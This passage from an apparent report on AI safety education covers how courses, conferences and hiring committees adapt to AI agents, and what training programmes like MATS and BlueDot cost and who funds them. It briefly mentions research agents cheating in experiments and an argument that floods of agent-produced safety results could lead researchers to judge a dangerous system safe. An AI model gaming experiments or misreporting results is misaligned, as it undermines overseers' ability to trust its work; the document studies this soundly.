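In 2025, Harvard encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could and said it would expect more ambitious projects in return. Rinberg thought that requiring students to change the published experiment took them a bit further than running a coding agent on someone else's code, but that AI might eventually make this too easy as well. A teacher could choose papers without public code, where agents are weakest, but beginners are weakest there too, and the next models may not have this weakness. Stanford's written walk-through made copying harder, but it now offers little protection because a model can write it.

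*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Christian Kästner, 2026) describes a more thorough change at Carnegie Mellon. The course teaches 100 to 170 students to build software around machine-learning models. They may use AI for everything except exams and don't have to disclose it. Kästner no longer relies on work done at home to test understanding. Students still hand in a report, which an AI may write, but only to help the staff navigate the code. The grade also depends on exams, a video demonstration and a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant after every assignment.

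The conversation is graded pass or fail and counts for 20 per cent of the assignment's points. Students can see sample questions beforehand, so some memorise an AI's answers, and the teaching assistants try to test their understanding with follow-up questions. Quite a few students fail at first, but they can try again without losing points, so a strict teaching assistant only takes up more of their time.

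Kästner admits that some of the changes go against the evidence on good teaching, which favours frequent exercises with little at stake over a few important exams. Students used to be able to correct and resubmit work for full credit. Some began to submit an AI's first attempt unread and let the graders find the mistakes, so resubmission now carries a 10 per cent penalty.

A research course could find the staff time for these conversations. One round with 65 students would take just over 16 hours, or about four hours for each of Harvard's four teaching fellows. Princeton's debates about papers already test students in person, but a student who argues well about someone else's experiment may not understand their own.

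The instructor of an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell instead abolished exams. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a ten-week term in spring 2026 with 46 students, who had to use AI. They were also supposed to build a small language model from scratch, so that they would understand the tool they depended on. When time ran short, team projects took up the classes planned for this, and the language model became an optional reading. Several students said it was what they had most wanted to learn.

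Pisan also asked groups of students to design a fair grading policy for such a course. All but one of the groups whose weightings appear in the summary brought back a supervised, handwritten or oral test, and four gave it most of the marks. Students objected to the instructor's use of AI for slides and feedback. One wrote that "it felt like I was being taught by Claude". Another found it harder to avoid using AI because the assignments came with the prompts that had generated them.

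Neither instructor measured whether students learned more. Kästner's design looks better for a research course because an assistant can ask why a student ran one experiment and not another. Pisan's experience is a warning about schedules, since Northeastern and Stanford teach methods alongside or before the project. If the project crowds out those lessons, students may finish with a paper they cannot check.

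### Conferences and hiring committees face the same problem

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because people can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers fear too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

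STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the names of their authors, who must disclose any substantial use of AI and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear and present the work. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

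STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665, so the number doubled despite the limit of five. A video also shows less than a conversation, since the speaker can rehearse it and nobody can interrupt.

AI safety students are more likely to submit to ICLR, one of the conferences Northeastern's course aims for, than to STOC. STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. With that many papers to review, acceptance probably depends more on luck than it used to, so employers can learn less from whether a student's paper was accepted.

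*How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) finds problems with nearly all the evidence that hiring committees use. AI inflates the number of papers. Candidates will word their disclosures of AI use carefully once committees start judging those disclosures. Recommendation letters were always too kind, and AI now seems to write many of them. Committees may also reward people who can afford better models. MATS uses language models to score applications, so in its first round one model may well be assessing what another wrote.

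A group of theory faculty, whose statement Fortnow recommends, proposes that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would then test how well the candidate understands these works, for instance by asking for an explanation at a blackboard. The limit removes the incentive to produce papers in bulk, but it disadvantages newcomers. Someone who finished ten papers before July 2026 could show all ten, while a student who started that autumn could never show more than three. Such details matter in a poor job market, and many universities without large endowments have cut or frozen hiring, according to Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026).

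### Does the field still need beginners?

The field may need fewer beginners because agents now run many of the routine experiments that junior researchers traditionally ran, for a few dollars an hour. A mentor with an hour a week to spare may get more done by instructing an agent than by explaining the same experiment to a newcomer. Beginners may also have little time to become useful. Someone who takes a course in spring 2027, goes on to a summer fellowship and stays for a year's extension will be looking for a job in autumn 2028, and nobody knows what agents will still be unable to do by then.

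The case for needing more people rests on what agents do badly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at deciding what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. Agents excelled in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks. A slide from the University of Chicago's spring 2026 course on language models divides science into selection, production and evaluation, and concludes that as AI makes production easier, scientists must invest more in selection and evaluation.

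Evaluation also gets harder as agents produce more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about safety research. Researchers cannot directly measure whether a highly capable system is safe, so they test stand-ins for safety, such as honesty, and judge how much evidence the results provide. Agents could produce far more of these results than people can read, and the results could share errors that are hard to spot. Researchers might then conclude that a dangerous system was safe, even if no agent tried to deceive them.

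David Bau's experience shows that a person can supervise an agent without understanding enough to judge its work. In the Bau Lab essay about the fractal program, Bau says he understood perhaps a tenth of the code. When the agent offered him two ways of building something, he didn't know how either worked, so he had to choose without being able to tell which would cope with larger tasks or contain a subtle bug. Bau is a professor of computer science and had written the original program himself, and a beginner in the same position would be guessing.

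The case for bringing more people into the field is weakest here, because agents increase the need for good judgement, which beginners mostly lack, so the immediate demand is for experienced researchers. But many of those researchers learned to recognise suspicious results by producing some themselves as beginners. If agents take over the routine experiments, newcomers will need another way to learn this, and a course can have students do by hand what no employer would now pay them to do. Pisan defends building models from scratch on these grounds, but his students never got to try it, so the claim remains untested. Anyone who expects agents to acquire good judgement within two or three years will see little point in such training. If that takes longer, the field will probably need fewer people to run experiments, and courses will matter more as a place to learn to check them.

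### What a project can still show

A replicated figure with a fluent write-up no longer shows that a student can program, or even that they have read the paper. Harvard's entry task was good evidence of skill and commitment in the summer of 2025, but an applicant could now give most of a task like that to an agent.

The student's decisions are still informative if they are recorded. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method, and its reasons for choosing it, in a short paper that nobody could alter once the results came in. Students could do the same and add a prediction. If the prediction was wrong, a teaching fellow could ask why, which is hard to answer without having thought about the experiment.

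Choosing the right control is also good evidence of a student's ability. An agent that reran the code from Harvard's introspection project would get the same 70 per cent score on injection strength and could report a successful replication. A student who thought to compare that score with the score from always answering "moderate" would have found the problem without running anything.

Teachers could test students by giving them an agent's replication with a planted fault and 15 minutes to find it. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a test of whether research agents can locate where another agent cheated, and current agents do not do this well enough. For now, a student who can do it is useful to a supervisor with a hundred agent-written reports to read.

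## Who pays for and staffs these programmes, and can they last?

A teacher has to be able to find the faults in an agent's experiment to tell whether a student understands it, and most programmes already have too few people who can. Stanford's interpretability course had seven staff in spring 2026, including two from the start-up Goodfire, and still had to turn applicants away. Stanford told those applicants it would probably run the course again the next year.

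At Harvard, the head teaching fellow put a great deal of time into the 2025 course. Little of it went to the compulsory half-hour meetings, which took less than ten hours for all 19 groups. The staff also collected project ideas from outside researchers, held extra office hours and graded every paper. Most groups chose to meet the head teaching fellow, who was the most immersed in AI safety, so the four fellows were not interchangeable. The head teaching fellow expected later years to take less effort because the course structure would be settled.

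Reading groups are easier to staff. Two facilitators who lead ten people for two hours a week over eight weeks spend 32 hours between them, or about three per member. Someone who finished the programme last year can often facilitate.

Fellowships need mentors who do research themselves. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 participants. By summer 2026, it had 100 for 120. MATS can evidently find more mentors, but many of them now take only one fellow or share a stream with colleagues, so the shortage is probably more of senior researchers' time than of people willing to mentor.

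### What one place costs

Harvard has not published the full cost of its course, but the computing part is easy to estimate. The class did 19 final projects, at no more than about $500 each. If it did as many mini-projects at $50, computing cost at most

(19 × $500 + 19 × $50) / 65 = $161 per student,

and probably much less. The staff cost far more. Suppose that each teaching fellow costs the university $15,000 for the term and the professor's time costs $50,000. These are guesses, not Harvard's figures. Four teaching fellows and a professor would then cost $110,000, or about $1,690 per student, for a total of about $1,850. This leaves out the room, the administration and the guest lecturers' time. It also ignores tuition, which students would pay whatever course they took.

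The best cost figure for a reading group comes from BlueDot's 2022 course, which cost £440 per student, about $550 at that year's exchange rate. As a rough check, Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists a grant of $2,468,511 over two years. Half of that, divided among the 3,500 people BlueDot trained in 2024, is $353 each. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says the organisation raised $5 million that year, which would be $1,429 each. The true cost probably lies between the two, because BlueDot had income besides the grant and may not have spent everything it raised. A student group with volunteer facilitators pays for little beyond dinner and printing.

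Kidd puts the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. In summer 2026, $15,000 of this went to the stipend and $12,000 to compute, leaving $13,800 for housing, meals, travel and staff. The figure almost certainly excludes the extension. If three quarters of fellows stay on for six months at $5,000 a month, the stipend MATS offered in autumn 2026, the extra stipends add an average of $22,500 per fellow and bring the total to at least $63,300. Kidd's figure also covers only the cost of adding one person to an existing programme, so it may leave out much of the cost of permanent staff and offices.

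Paying for mentors' time would add little to the cost. Twelve hours at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid AI safety researchers in their comparison with agents, comes to $1,800. Mentors are scarce because few people can do the work, and spending more does not quickly produce more of them.

Dividing each cost by the hours a participant puts in gives a fairer comparison:

| Programme | Cost per participant | Participant's hours | Cost per hour |
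|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot course, 2022 | $550 | 30 | $18 |
| Harvard course, 2025 | $1,850 | 113 | $16 |
| MATS, without the extension | $40,800 | 480 | $85 |
| Anthropic Fellows | $125,000 | 680 | $184 |

The BlueDot hours are for its current course. Harvard's hours are 13 sessions of two and three-quarter hours each, plus the average homework over 14 weeks. The Anthropic figure covers only 17 weeks of stipend and about $60,000 of compute.

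An hour of the course costs about as much as an hour of the reading group. MATS costs five times as much per hour, but $27,000 of the $40,800 it spends per fellow goes to the fellow or to the fellow's experiments. Without that money, an hour costs $29, which still includes housing. Unlike a university, which charges people to attend, MATS pays them to work full time, and this is the main reason it is expensive.

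### One large funder

Much of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. BlueDot's 2024 grant came from it under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Under that name it also recommended two grants to MATS totalling $3.4 million and, in 2025, $2.3 million for the AI fellowships at ERA, the Cambridge organisation where one of the Harvard students' co-authors worked.

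These sums now look small next to Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. At Kidd's figure, three MATS rounds of 120 fellows would cost about $14.7 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of $1 billion. A large fellowship with a good record is therefore unlikely to run short of money soon. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its own staff time, and thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

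A shortage of grantmakers is a problem for courses because they need small grants, which still take staff time to review. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, estimates that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth $400 million in total, or about $1.8 million each on average. A professor's request for $10,000 for computing would be less than 1 per cent of that average. Manifund, an online platform that can decide within days, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, which is much closer to what a course needs. The Long-Term Future Fund gives grants of between $5,000 and $200,000, but it is reorganising and applicants may have to wait.

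Coefficient Giving has funded courses before. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Seminar* lists $6,500 for speakers' travel to a Stanford seminar led by Dorsa Sadigh, and *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023) acknowledges a course development grant for a Princeton philosophy seminar. One of the organisation's grantmakers has now invited faculty and graduate students who want to run a version of the Harvard course to get in touch, and said it may be able to help with administrative costs. The offer is useful, but administration is probably not the main obstacle. A grant that released a professor from teaching another course, or paid for two more teaching fellows, would do more to ease the staff shortage.

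The Bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving provided nearly three quarters of the listed funders' money in 2025 and will provide about 56 per cent in 2026. Its share is falling because other funders' giving is growing faster. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, may direct $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, may give $250 million. These figures are rough, include some money twice, and cover the whole field, not just training.

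Having more funders helps less if they depend on the same people. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both contributed to a new fund, Lightcone Commons. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on how well the company does. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation provided more than $200 million of the money the organisation directed in 2025 across all its causes.

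Funders and programmes also have close ties. Coefficient Giving helps to fund MATS, and its technical safety team mentors a stream there. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows in this stream help to lead grant investigations and shape the team's strategy. This is a sensible way to train grantmakers, whom the field lacks, but it makes Coefficient Giving less impartial when judging whether MATS works.

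BlueDot has grown fastest on this money. According to its site, it raised $25 million in 2025, five times as much as in 2024. It has raised $71 million in all, so $41 million came outside those two years, probably most of it in 2026. It plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year, and has begun making grants itself, totalling $12.6 million so far. With 50 salaries to pay, it would have to shrink in a bad year for donations, while a reading group run by volunteers could keep going by spending less on food.

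### Companies and government

Companies mostly pay for research and their own fellowships rather than courses. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto, the University of Illinois and Morgan State University among the recipients, which were chosen from over 100 proposals. Mace AI, a Miami company that tests AI agents for weaknesses, is paying for one doctoral student in interpretability and safety at the University of Virginia. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) describes a fellowship for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. A doctorate takes at least three years, so the laboratory will need either a renewal or another source of money.

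American universities have traditionally relied on the federal government for much of their research money, which can stop quickly. In spring 2025, the government froze $2.7 billion of Harvard's funding. That autumn, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences cut its doctoral places by more than half, and by about 75 per cent in the science division. Gerstein (2026), in *FAS to Restore Ph.D. Admissions to 80 Percent of Historical Levels*, reports that the faculty has since raised $100 million for doctoral fellowships, begun raising another $100 million, and restored places to 80 per cent of their usual number for the current admissions cycle.

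Even after this recovery, a department that usually admits 100 students a year and followed the overall pattern will have admitted about 130 over two years instead of 200. Doctoral students often start teaching a year or two after they arrive, so the gap may not affect research courses until 2027 or 2028. The Crimson's figures are not specific to computer science. Harvard's experience also may not be typical, since few universities were in such a public dispute with the government, but few could raise $100 million from donors to end such a dispute.

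Public funding for computing has held up better. The National Science Foundation has made a new award for a permanent national computing resource. Harvard may spend about $25 million on a GPU cluster open to the whole university, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). The cluster would be about the size of the Kempner Institute's, which has roughly 1,100 GPUs. If both plans work out, Harvard's students could have more computing power in 2028, but there could be fewer doctoral students to teach them to use it.

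### When the founder leaves

Princeton's AI safety course has already survived a change of teacher, which was possible because the university had a second professor who worked on the subject. Elad Hazan taught AI safety and alignment there about two years before Barak asked online for advice on the Harvard syllabus. Hazan's materials were online, with lecture slides available on request. Commenters on Barak's post, *Call for suggestions*, mentioned a newer version by Peter Henderson, the spring 2025 seminar with the debates. They also mentioned similar courses by Roger Grosse at Toronto and by Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford.

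The University of Massachusetts Amherst has given a new course number to its graduate course on the harms and security of AI systems, which includes a lot of hands-on model training (*COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI (formerly CS 690F)*, 2026). The old number looks like one for special topics, which departments use to try out courses. A course with its own place in the catalogue is easier to keep when its first teacher goes on leave, because students and advisers expect it to exist.

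Barak taught Harvard's course both times, so it has not had to continue without him. The phage course continued for more than two decades after Delbrück stopped being its main instructor, but it belonged to a laboratory whose director wanted it.

Programmes outside universities have a more mixed record. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* records a grant for the third MATS cohort, when the programme was still a collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS has since become an independent organisation and grown to many times its earlier size. Reading groups have lasted by spreading. In 2026, for example, MIT AI Alignment still used the name AI Safety Fundamentals for a syllabus it had largely rewritten.

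RAISE, the early online course, closed. AI Safety Camp's organisers warned that the next camp might be the last for lack of funds, though it ran again in 2026. The Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, seems to have stopped for a time, since Kidd credits former MATS staff with "(re)found[ing]" it. All three depended on donations or on a few organisers. But these cases are not good evidence that university courses last longer, because a charity has to tell its donors when it closes, while a university can stop running a seminar without announcing it.

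### Can anyone copy a course whose teacher has left?

Companies can pay teachers far more than universities can. Anthropic's residency pays professors at a rate of up to $500,000 a year. Barak divides his working time between OpenAI and Harvard (boazbarak), and a former member of the MATS team now manages Anthropic's outside partnerships in AI safety. Shared appointments may be a reasonable compromise, since Harvard might have had no course without one. They also put the course at risk, because either employer could ask for more of the teacher's time.

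People usually reply that losing one teacher matters little when the syllabus is public. Harvard has put its readings, assignments, student papers and most of its lectures online, which could save a new teacher months of preparation. The head teaching fellow thinks a similar course would be worthwhile even without famous guests, and people elsewhere have asked about running one. The reply is clearly right for reading groups, since dozens of student groups have adapted Ngo's curriculum.

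Research courses are harder to copy using recorded lectures, because groups need staff to tell them in October that their question is too big, or to notice that a control is missing. Harvard's students were also mostly graduate-level and could cope with vague instructions, and the head teaching fellow doubts that an undergraduate version would have gone as well. Northeastern's laboratory-based design would be even harder to copy.

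A university that wants its course to last should therefore treat having a second person who can teach it as more important than the next grant. The cheapest way is to have a junior colleague or senior doctoral student teach alongside the founder from the first year. Hiring a new professor would be better, but many universities have frozen hiring, and anyone qualified could probably earn more at a company.
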